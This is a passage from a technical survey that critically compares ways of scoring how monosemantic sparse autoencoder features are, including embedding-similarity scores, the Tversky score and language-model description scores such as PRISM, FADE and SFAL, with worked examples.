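In the second row, three pairs have non-zero weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, so the score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.1) / 2.24 = 0.39. In the last row, all six pairs count equally, so the score is their mean similarity.

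The formula above comes from the version published at NeurIPS. The first preprint divides by $N(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of images, instead of by the sum of the weights. Under that formula, a latent active on 1% of the images could score at most 0.0001. But the preprint reports the same scores as the final version, up to 1.00, so the mistake was probably in the written formula and not in the calculation.

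For a large set of images, the MS is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding, where each image is weighted by its share of the feature's total activation. The average has length 1 if the embeddings all point the same way, and is much shorter if they point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel out. This formula is easier to compute because it doesn't require comparing every pair of images, and it also explains several of the score's properties.

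### One broad concept or two narrow ones

Suppose a latent responds equally to a large group of parrot images and a large group of telephone images, and pairs of images have a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between groups. Half of the pairs are within a group, so the score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. A latent for a single broad concept, such as "animals outdoors", would get the same MS if every pair of its images had a similarity of 0.5. A histogram of the similarities would distinguish the two latents, because the polysemantic one would have one peak at 0.9 and another at 0.1.

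The MS also changes slowly as a second meaning appears. With the same similarities, a latent with 90% of its activation on parrots and 10% on telephones scores 0.76. It is hard to tell from this score whether a latent has a small unrelated meaning or just a slightly looser concept.

The score improves on reading a list of top images because it also counts weaker activations. If telephones activate the latent a tenth as strongly as parrots do but are ten times as common, they make up half of the total activation and the score falls to 0.50.

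Requiring whole images to be similar is also stricter than requiring them to share a concept. A latent for polka dots might activate on a dress, a mug and a mushroom. If the encoder mainly represents objects, the embeddings of these images differ and the latent gets a low score, even though it responds to one concept. The encoder therefore determines which concepts can score well. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) makes the choice of similarity measure explicit by scoring the latents of SAEs for satellite data twice, by how similar the places look and by how close together they are.

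The MS measures purity but not concentration. Two identical parrot latents would both score 0.90, whereas duplicates halve the FMS. Pach and colleagues checked separately for duplicates in an SAE with 12,288 latents by comparing the latents' top 16 images. Only about 0.02% of pairs shared any top image, and only 20 pairs shared more than half of their combined images. This rules out widespread copying, but one concept could still be split between latents. For example, if one latent responds to green parrots and another to red ones, their top images don't overlap.

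### Why raw neurons all get the same score

Pach and colleagues applied the MS to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In every layer they tested, the best and worst raw neurons both score 0.01, while the best SAE latents score between 0.57 and 1.00. The raw neurons' scores show very little about the neurons, so this gap is weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears.

The neurons in each layer have an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. This is probably roughly the mean similarity of two random images under DINOv2, since a thousand neurons across early and late layers are unlikely to be equally monosemantic to three decimal places. A feature whose activation is unrelated to the image's content would get this score, which Benson and colleagues call the uniform level. In their satellite data, the uniform level is 0.262. The raw dimensions average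 0.265, and the components found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis average 0.262.

The rescaling in step 3 causes this. A raw neuron can have negative values, and rescaling moves its lowest value to 0. Suppose a neuron's values run from −5 to 5, and it is at 5 on parrots, which make up 1% of the images, and close to 0 on nearly everything else. After rescaling, parrots have an activation of 1 and most other images have about 0.5. Pairs of parrots make up only 0.04% of the total weight. If parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and other pairs 0.01, the neuron scores 0.01 even though its strongest activations are all on parrots. Replacing negative values with zero before rescaling would raise its score to about 0.90.

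SAE latents are zero on most images, so they don't have this problem. The gap between 0.01 and 0.57 therefore partly reflects where a unit's zero lies. Real CLIP neurons are probably also polysemantic, and Pach and colleagues show one whose top images range from cellphones to rulers. But a fair comparison would score the positive and negative halves of each neuron separately. The same caution applies to the finding that about 90% of the latents beat the original neurons when the SAE has no more latents than the layer has neurons, because a latent only has to be slightly more selective than chance to do so.

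### Results by width and sparsity

The scores are more informative for comparing SAEs with each other. Pach and colleagues trained two types of SAE on CLIP's activations for ImageNet images. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of images, so $K$ is the average number kept per image. The Matryoshka version of BatchTopK adds nested subsets of latents. The results below are for the last layer with $K = 20$, using DINOv2 as the encoder. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains.

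| Expansion factor | Best MS, BatchTopK | Best MS, Matryoshka | Mean MS, BatchTopK | Mean MS, Matryoshka | $R^2$, BatchTopK | $R^2$, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 70.1% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 74.6% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 78.6% | 77.6% |
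| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 79.1% | 78.2% |

The best score mostly rises with width, and Pach and colleagues conclude that wider SAEs find more monosemantic units. However, the maximum of 49,152 latents would usually exceed the maximum of 768 even if the typical latent were no better. The mean score for the Matryoshka SAE peaks at an expansion factor of 4 and is lower at 64 than at 1. Pach and colleagues see the same fall when they plot the scores of all the latents in order, but they point out that the number of latents above any given score still increases with width. That increase helps someone looking for a few good latents, but the widest SAE is a poor choice for interpreting a random one.

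The latents with perfect scores at an expansion factor of 64 are probably active on just a few near-duplicate images. A score of 1.00 requires images that the encoder represents almost identically, and even a good latent that activates on close-up photographs of koalas scores only 0.9.

The lowest scores are firmer evidence that some latents fire on very few images. At an expansion factor of 64, the worst Matryoshka latent in the last layer scores −0.12. The average pairwise similarity of $n$ vectors cannot be less than $-1/(n-1)$, so a score of −0.12 is possible only if the latent is active on about nine images or fewer, or has most of its activation on that few. The average latent in this SAE would be active on only about 23 of the 50,000 images in the benchmark that accompanies the MS. Benson and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out features that are active on fewer than 20 samples,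 which seems a sensible rule for any use of the MS.

Changing $K$ has a larger effect than changing the width. These are Matryoshka SAEs for the same layer:

| $K$ | Best MS | Mean MS | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

(The preprint gives the expansion factor here as 16, but all the values for $K = 20$ match the SAE with an expansion factor of 1, so that is probably the correct one.)

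With an expansion factor of 1, the SAE has 768 latents. If $K = 1$ as well, most images activate only one latent, and the average latent is active on about 0.13% of the images, which is close to the share in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (about 0.1%). The SAE is then close to an ordinary method for clustering the images into 768 groups, so we would expect images in the same group to be alike. But one latent per image is too few to describe what CLIP represents, and the SAE loses more than two thirds of the variance. Pach and colleagues chose $K = 20$ as a compromise.

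Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found the same trade-off in TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents. For CLIP on ImageNet, raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the mean MS from 0.50 to 0.42 and raised $R^2$ from 0.78 to 0.87. They reduced the trade-off by penalizing the activations that a TopK SAE discards, which the ordinary reconstruction loss does not push towards zero. For CLIP at $K = 32$, the penalty raised the mean MS from 0.50 to 0.53 without a meaningful change in $R^2$. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, it raised the mean MS from 0.35 to 0.47.

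The same penalty also improved a measure based on labels. Jacquier and colleagues took the ImageNet class that most often activates each latent and computed its share of the latent's total activation. For the vision transformer, the penalty raised the average share from 0.42 to 0.55. The average share fell as $K$ increased in every model they tested. Within one model, then, the SAEs that are purer by MS are also purer by class labels.

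### Anisotropy

Comparisons between models are much less reliable. At $K = 32$, Jacquier and colleagues' ordinary TopK SAEs for ImageNet give these averages:

| SAE for | Mean MS | Share of activation on the main class |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Vision transformer | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The vision transformer has the lowest MS but the highest class purity. This may be largely because Jacquier and colleagues measured similarity with each model's own embeddings, whose geometry differs from model to model.

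Embeddings are anisotropic if they crowd around one direction instead of spreading out evenly. Even unrelated images then have a high cosine similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports a mean similarity between images of 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. Using each of these models as the encoder for the MS gave scores in the same order, highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the SAE had been trained on.

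As a simple model of this inflation, suppose every embedding contains the same fixed component, which contributes $c$ to every cosine similarity, and the rest of the embedding varies with the image. A similarity of $s$ in the varying part becomes $c + (1-c)s$, and the MS changes in the same way. With $c = 0.5$, this compresses scores between 0 and 1 into the range 0.5 to 1 and raises the lowest scores the most. The pure parrot feature in the first example rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the feature that responds to one parrot and the phone rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the equally active feature from 0.23 to 0.62.

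If this model is roughly right, it is easy to correct for anisotropy. Let $u$ be the uniform level, and replace the MS with $(\text{MS} - u)/(1 - u)$. An unselective feature then gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever the encoder. The preprint's appendix makes it possible to try this, because Pach and colleagues scored the same Matryoshka SAEs with both DINOv2 and a smaller version of CLIP as the encoder. The corrected values below use the raw neurons' average as an estimate of $u$:

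| Features in CLIP's last layer | Mean MS, DINOv2 | Mean MS, CLIP | Corrected, DINOv2 | Corrected, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Expansion factor 1 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Expansion factor 4 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Expansion factor 64 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Before the correction, the CLIP-based scores are up to four times as high as the DINOv2-based scores for the same latents. After it, the two sets of scores are fairly close. The remaining differences may arise because the two encoders represent different inputs as similar.

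Benson and colleagues recommend reporting every MS alongside the uniform level and the score of an SAE with a random decoder, which is already much of the way to a trained SAE's score. Without the uniform level, a reader cannot tell whether 0.48 is a good score, because it would be excellent for an average latent with DINOv2 but is what a raw neuron gets with CLIP.

Anisotropy is less of a problem when comparing features under a single encoder. In the simple model, it doesn't change how the features rank by MS. When people compare the top images of two features, they usually judge the feature with the higher MS to be more focused.

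### The Tversky Monosemanticity Score

Filus and Pokuciński respond to anisotropy by removing the encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) represents each image by the set of SAE latents active on it, and treats two images as similar if their sets overlap. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge similarity by weighing the features two things share against those that only one has.

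A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its own average on the training data. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents active on image $n$. The similarity of two images is

$$T(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha |B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta |B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

The numerator counts the latents active on both images. The other two terms in the denominator count those active on only one, weighted by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1, which turns the formula into the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number active on at least one image. To score a latent, they sample up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active and average the pairs' similarities.

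A monosemantic latent should tend to activate with the same other latents. For example, a latent for bird wings should often activate with latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent activates with different latents depending on which of its meanings is present.

In one example, the TMS works better than the MS. One latent in an SAE for DINOv3 responds to islands and musical instruments, and another responds to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The MS is about 0.3 for both and slightly higher for the more mixed one. The TMS is 0.12 for the latent with two meanings and 0.05 for the other.

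However, the TMS also averages over pairs, so it has the same difficulty with two tight groups. If the sets of active latents are identical within each group and almost disjoint between groups, the score is slightly above 0.5.

### Agreement between the TMS and the MS

Filus and Pokuciński compared the two scores in 54 SAEs: TopK and BatchTopK versions for three models, with three values of $K$ and three expansion factors. For each SAE they computed the Spearman correlation across latents, which is 1 if two scores put the latents in exactly the same order. They used the model that the SAE was trained on as the encoder for the MS. The table gives the range over the six SAEs in each cell:

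| SAEs for | $K = 10$ | $K = 32$ | $K = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.22 to 0.54 | 0.58 to 0.77 | 0.78 to 0.90 |

The correlations are always positive and mostly high, even though the TMS gets all its information about how the images look from the SAE. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its anisotropy.

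This explanation is doubtful. CLIP is equally anisotropic at every $K$, yet at $K = 64$ the agreement is as good as for DINOv3. Adding a constant to all similarities also can't change a rank correlation, so anisotropy could only affect the agreement in a more complicated way.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the disagreement at low $K$ has more to do with activation strength than with geometry. Filus and Pokuciński also correlated the TMS with the variance of the embeddings of the images that activate each latent. This variance is closely related to the MS, although they present it as an independent check. For embeddings of length 1, it equals one minus the squared length of their average, so it is essentially one minus an MS that gives every active image the same weight. For CLIP's TopK SAEs at $K = 10$, the TMS has correlations of −0.74 to −0.81 with this variance but only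 0.47 to 0.54 with the MS. The variance and the MS both use CLIP embeddings, but the MS weights images by activation, while the TMS and the variance only use whether a latent is active.

When scores are averaged over each SAE, the three models are closer on the TMS than on the MS, but CLIP still has the highest average in 13 of 18 configurations. Some of CLIP's lead could be due to its SAEs being smaller. Its embeddings have 512 dimensions and BLIP2's have 1,408, so an SAE for CLIP has far fewer latents at the same expansion factor. Two random sets of 64 latents would share four on average if drawn from 1,024, but only about 1.5 if drawn from 2,816.

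The averages also leave out any latent with a TMS of zero, including those that never exceed their threshold, so they cover very different numbers of latents. For BLIP2 with $K = 10$ and an expansion factor of 8, only 630 of the 11,264 latents in the TopK SAE have any active images, compared with 9,104 in the BatchTopK SAE. Filus and Pokuciński find that TopK SAEs score higher at $K = 10$, but in this case they are comparing a small minority of the TopK SAE's latents with most of the BatchTopK SAE's.

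### Concepts that appear in many contexts

The most serious weakness of the TMS is that it measures the whole context in which a latent is active. Suppose ten latents are active on each image, and one of them responds only to parrots. It activates on a parrot in a rainforest, a parrot in a cage and a cartoon parrot on a pirate's shoulder. If two of these images share only the parrot latent, each has nine others, and the similarity is 1 / (1 + 9 + 9) = 1/19, or about 0.05. The latent is perfectly pure but gets almost the lowest score possible. If parrots only appeared in rainforests, the images might share five latents, and the score would rise to 5/15 = 0.33 even though the parrot latent itself was the same.

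This is a problem for the latents people most want to find. A concept such as "red", "written text" or "danger" is useful because it applies in many situations, but the more widely it applies, the lower its TMS. The MS has the same weakness to some extent, as the polka dots showed, but an image encoder may still represent two very different photographs as similar if both have a parrot as their main subject.

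The minimum score also depends on $K$. Two images that activate the same latent share at least that one. If they share no others, their similarity is 1/19 with ten active latents per image, 1/63 with 32 and 1/127 with 64. Differences of this size matter, because Filus and Pokuciński report a mean TMS of only 0.084 for one SAE with $K = 32$. The formula could partly explain their finding that TopK SAEs score much higher at $K = 10$ than at larger $K$.

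Other properties of an SAE can raise the TMS without making any latent purer. If an SAE has three copies of the parrot latent, images that have only parrots in common share three latents instead of one, and their similarity rises from 0.05 to 3/17 = 0.18. The same duplicates lower the FMS. Latents that are active on nearly every image also raise the TMS. If five of an image's ten active latents are of this kind, two images that have only parrots in common share six latents, and their similarity is 6/14 = 0.43. This effect resembles anisotropy, but the shared component is in the SAE instead of the encoder.

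Filus and Pokuciński recognise that uninformative latents which are active together could distort the score, and suggest also checking the variance of the embeddings. This is good advice, but it requires the embeddings that the TMS was designed to avoid. A correction like the one for the MS would suit that purpose better. It would subtract the average overlap between random pairs of images from each latent's score. This would remove most of the effect of latents that are always active, although a pure latent for a concept found in many contexts would still score low.

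## Scores computed from written descriptions of a feature

A latent that responds to polka dots gets a low MS if the image encoder mainly represents objects, even though it can be described in two words. Many researchers therefore score features using written descriptions. A language model writes a description of the feature, and the automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where the feature is active.

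### From passages to a score

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and collect passages that activate the feature, with the most active tokens marked.
2. Give these passages to a language model, called the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a scorer, which may be the same model. The scorer predicts where the feature is active, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

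In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. In their scoring method, called simulation, a scorer uses the description to predict an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *FADE* that simulation can be expensive and tends to favor broad descriptions.

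*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) uses two simpler tests. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some words are highlighted, and the scorer judges whether the feature is active on those words. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "shall" in contracts. The description "legal text" would do well in detection but badly in fuzzing, because the scorer couldn't use it to tell the right highlights from the wrong ones. For this reason, *Group-SAE* (2024) describes fuzzing as close to simulation.

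SAEBench uses a form of detection. One model writes the description and then predicts which held-out passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

Scoring a feature's description costs more than generating it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of about $5 to generate descriptions for 540 latents and $45 to score them, using 100 passages per test. At that rate, describing and scoring a million latents would cost over $90,000, so most published scores cover a small sample.

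### A detection score worked by hand

Suppose a latent is active on legal text and on Hebrew. The test has 50 passages that activate it (40 legal, 10 Hebrew) and 50 random passages that don't. Here are invented results for three descriptions:

| Description | "Yes" on active passages | "Yes" on inactive passages | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 38 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
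| Legal text or Hebrew | 48 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Formal or foreign-language text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of active passages that get a "yes". When a latent serves as a detector for a concept, as in the FMS, impurity lowers precision. In this test the description predicts the latent, so impurity lowers recall instead. For example, Hebrew passages that activate a latent described as "legal text" lower recall. Low precision means that the latent is inactive on many passages that fit its description.

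The most accurate description in the table lists two unrelated concepts. If the latent were active only on legal text, the same scorer would match the description to 95% of its active passages, and the accuracy would still be about 0.95. The score therefore cannot distinguish the pure latent from the polysemantic one. The scorer worked correctly, because "legal text or Hebrew" is a correct description. The score measures whether someone can describe the latent, which is as easy with two concepts as with one.

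The third description covers both concepts without the word "or" and still scores higher than "legal text", so banning lists would not solve the problem. It scores well despite being so broad because few random passages fit it. Suppose the latent is active on 1% of passages in ordinary text. The third description would also fit about 12% of the other passages, so only about 8% of the passages that fit it would activate the latent.

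*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of inaccurate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but it responds to the programming language Dart. When a language model wrote texts from the description, none of them activated the latent. Neuronpedia described another latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

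Harder negative examples can expose descriptions like these. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. For the Dart latent, these might be instructions for JavaScript. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a description by the harmonic mean of "activation coverage" and "boundary rejection", so a description has to do well on both. These tests penalize broad descriptions, but a correct list would still pass.

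### Treating the score as monosemanticity

Some papers nevertheless treat the score as a measure of monosemanticity. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use it to compare SAEs whose latents are divided into groups called experts. They write that a high score means "the feature represents a single, coherent concept, which is the definition of high monosemanticity".

In their account of the test, the scorer reads new passages that activate the feature and decides whether they fit the theme of its strongest passages. If every test passage is active, a theme broad enough to fit anything gets a perfect score. (Their results include a category labelled "not", presumably for inactive passages, so the actual test may have been stricter.)

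Their own case study shows why a separate check is needed. They read the top five tokens for each of the eight features most active on the word "apples" in one sentence. They could not find a common concept for one feature and labelled it polysemantic. Two others represent Apple the company. Each could get a high score, because a feature's score does not depend on whether another feature duplicates it.

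One explanation often describes many features, which McCann (2026) calls a collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. Features with different descriptions can also be hard to tell apart. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tests five coffee latents from one SAE on groups of words, each chosen to fit one latent's description. All five latents were active on every group, and none was clearly more active on its own.

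A low score is also ambiguous. The latent may be polysemantic, the explainer may have described a good latent badly, or the scorer may have misapplied a good description. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* drops the description and tests the latent more directly.

### Strong activations and weak ones

The choice of test passages can hide a second meaning. Suppose Hebrew activates the latent in the table only weakly. If the test takes its active passages from the strongest activations, it contains no Hebrew, and the description "legal text" scores about 0.95 instead of 0.86. Bricken and colleagues warned about this problem for people reading lists of top examples, and it also affects a language model reading the same list.

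Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions scored significantly better when the explainer was given examples from across the range of activations instead of only the top ones. This may be because descriptions based on the top examples are too narrow for the weaker ones. The language-specific study mentioned above also samples across the range, taking its 50 active passages evenly from ten bands of activation strength.

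Reported scores also depend on activation strength. Xu and colleagues found that scores rose in higher bands of activation for every SAE they tested. They expected this, because strong activations are the clearest examples of a feature. The rise also means that a score from the top band gives little information about weaker activations, which are usually much more common.

Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For each of several latents, they had another language model rate how well about 1,000 activations matched the proposed concept. Weaker activations tended to keep some connection to the concept, often through related concepts. These ratings test purity better than a list of top examples does, but the team chose latents with straightforward interpretations, so the results may not hold for typical latents.

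A sample can miss a feature's rare meanings even when it deliberately includes passages that activate the feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens would contain no active ones 99% of the time, so it could not test any description of the feature. Deliberately adding active passages fixes this, but if Los Angeles accounts for only 2% of the feature's activations, a sample of 50 active passages will miss it more than a third of the time.

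No sampling rule can find a meaning that is missing from the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed this for BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 looked like song titles, or at least were structured like them. In other datasets, the pattern was different. The paper suggests that a direction can match a concept within one dataset without matching it in general, and recommends using several datasets. The finding concerns neurons, but the same could happen with an SAE latent, and a scorer that draws its test passages from the explainer's dataset would not detect the problem.

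Descriptions of neurons also did badly in a stricter test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated each of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. The paper also tested whether the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied, and found little or no effect. Inaccurate descriptions may partly explain these results, but few polysemantic neurons could pass a test that allows only one concept.

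### PRISM: several descriptions per feature

A direct response to the problem of lists is to write several descriptions and compare them. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, where a passage's activation is the average over its tokens.
2. Turn the passages into embeddings and sort them into five clusters.
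3. Have a language model describe each cluster from its 20 most active passages.
4. Compute the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions. They call this the polysemanticity score, though a high value means that the feature is monosemantic.

The descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron, which earlier work had labelled as possibly monosemantic, included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

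Like the MS, this average can't distinguish two tight groups, such as three descriptions of legal text and two of Hebrew, from five loosely related descriptions. The clusters also depend on whole passages, so separate clusters may reflect a single concept in different contexts. The average still misses any second meaning that appears only at lower activations, because all the passages come from the top 1%.

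Kopf and colleagues check each description by having a language model write ten texts from it. They then compute the AUC, which is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than a random text does, so chance is 0.5. Each column below averages about 60 features. "Gemma Scope" is a set of public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

| AUC | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small latents | Gemma Scope latents |
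|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, mean of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

PRISM's advantage on neurons comes from choosing the best of five descriptions after seeing the results. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons. The mean AUC was 0.52, but choosing the best of five raised it to 0.65. The real descriptions still beat this control by 0.20, so the best one usually describes something that activates the neuron.

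If a neuron responded to all five concepts, texts about any of them should activate it, and the mean score would be close to the best score. The large gap between the best score, 0.85, and the mean, 0.65, suggests that some of the other four descriptions don't name real triggers. If so, the variety among the descriptions partly reflects the explainer's errors, and the neuron may have fewer meanings than PRISM's descriptions imply.

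PRISM's score may overstate how monosemantic SAE latents are. Gemma Scope's latents have the most similar descriptions in every layer, which makes them the most monosemantic by this score, but texts written from even the best of a latent's five descriptions barely activate it more than random texts do. Five vague descriptions can resemble each other without being true of the latent. The polysemanticity score is therefore informative only for features whose descriptions pass the AUC test.

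Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE latents. This may be partly an artefact of the paper's AUC formula, which counts a tie as a failure. Ties are common for latents because they are often zero on both the text written for them and the random text. A latent that is active on half of the texts written for it and on no random text would score 0.5 under this formula, but 0.75 under the usual one, which counts a tie as half a success. If the code follows the formula, this could also explain how the mean for Gemma Scope fell below chance.

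PRISM also tested passages with weaker activations. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best description had an AUC of 0.85 whether the passages came from the top 1% of activations or the top quarter. With passages from the bottom quarter, the AUC was 0.69, hardly better than the 0.68 for descriptions of clusters of random sentences. Weak activations in these neurons therefore seem to follow no pattern that the explainer could describe.

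### FADE: four scores for one description

Puri and colleagues keep a single description but split its score into four:

- Clarity compares texts that a language model writes from the description with random natural texts. It is $|2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.
- Responsiveness uses natural texts, some with the feature's highest activations and some with lower ones. A language model rates whether each expresses the concept, and Puri and colleagues apply the same formula after discarding unclear cases.
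- Purity uses the same ratings but measures average precision. Going down the list from the most active text, it takes the share of texts so far that express the concept, and averages this share over the positions of the concept texts.
- Faithfulness measures how far changing the feature's activation can increase the share of outputs that express the concept.

Purity is a separate score because responsiveness can be high even when a latent responds most strongly to texts that don't fit its description. Suppose the five texts that most activate a latent are in Hebrew, the next five are legal, and 90 others activate it weakly and are neither. The description is "legal text". Each legal text has a higher activation than 90 of the 95 other texts, so responsiveness is 2 × 90/95 − 1 = 0.89. The precision at the five legal texts is 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, so purity, the average of these, is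 only 0.35.

Separate scores also help diagnose bad descriptions. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". It had high responsiveness and purity but low clarity, because the description was wrong and texts written about belts did not activate the feature, which was itself fine. Another feature had a description that captured its main concept but had low purity, which Puri and colleagues interpret as clear polysemanticity.

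They also tested whether selecting features by simulation score finds pure ones. Among 1,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with published descriptions, they selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These neurons had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full set, and their purity was worse. The explainer that wrote the descriptions had been trained on descriptions selected for high simulation scores, which may explain the lower purity. Selecting by simulation score is a poor way to find monosemantic features, at least for this set of descriptions.

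However, as Puri and colleagues state explicitly, FADE does not measure monosemanticity either. They allow a feature to encode unrelated topics as long as the description covers them all. In the example, changing the description to "legal text or Hebrew" would raise purity from 0.35 to 1 without changing the latent. FADE's purity matches purity as defined here only if the description names a single concept, which someone has to check separately.

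### SFAL: comparing descriptions with co-activation

*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) does not use a scorer. Its Semantic-Functional Alignment Score is based on the assumption that latents with similar descriptions tend to be active together. For each latent, the method makes two ranked lists of neighbours. One contains the latents with the most similar descriptions, measured by the cosine similarity of text embeddings. The other contains the latents that most often occur with it in the same stretch of 256 tokens, measured by the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

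Suppose two latents are each active in 100 of 10,000 stretches, and both are active in 50. Then 50 stretches have only the first, 50 have only the second, and 9,850 have neither:

$$\phi = \frac{50 \times 9850 - 50 \times 50}{\sqrt{100 \times 9900 \times 100 \times 9900}} = 0.49$$

If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about one stretch and $\phi$ would be close to 0. The final score is 1 if the lists agree perfectly and close to 0 if they have little in common.

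SFAL needs little compute. The experiments, on SAEs with 16,000 and 32,000 latents, took two hours on one GPU. SFAL's agreement with human ratings was broadly similar to that of fuzzing. But its underlying assumption can fail. Mercorio and colleagues give the example of a verb and its object, which often occur together but mean different things. Correct descriptions of the latents for such a pair would lower the score.

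SFAL also has no way to penalize a description that lists unrelated meanings. A latent for legal text and Hebrew occurs with other legal latents and other Hebrew latents, and the embedding of "legal text or Hebrew" is probably fairly close to those of both groups' descriptions. The latents that occur with it could match the latents with similar descriptions well, because its description is accurate about both meanings.

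### Averaging over latents

Papers that compare SAEs usually average the score over latents with equal weight. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides the latents that matter most. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. Across the SAEs they studied, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten latents that were active most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and over 30% in some SAEs. Even in the smallest SAE, ten latents make up only 0.25% of an equally weighted average.

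This matters because dominant latents are systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, according to Zhang and Wang. An SAE can therefore have a good average score while much of its activation comes from latents that nobody can describe well. Dominance also tends to be higher in sparser SAEs. For GPT-2 small, this held in 17 of the 18 combinations of width and architecture they tested, so making an SAE sparser may partly just concentrate its activation in fewer latents.

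Zhang and Wang interpret the low scores of dominant latents as hidden polysemanticity. However, a latent that is active on a large share of text may instead represent a single concept that is hard to put into words, such as a position in the sentence or a general register of writing. An explainer would struggle to describe either kind of latent, so a low score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

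## How well the scores agree with human judgement

The definition of monosemanticity refers to concepts that a person could name, so an obvious check on any score is whether people agree with it. Agreement depends on what researchers show people and what they ask them. They might ask people to choose the more focused of two sets of images, or to predict whether a new image will activate a feature, and a score that matches people on one task may not match them on the other.

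### Choosing the more focused set of images

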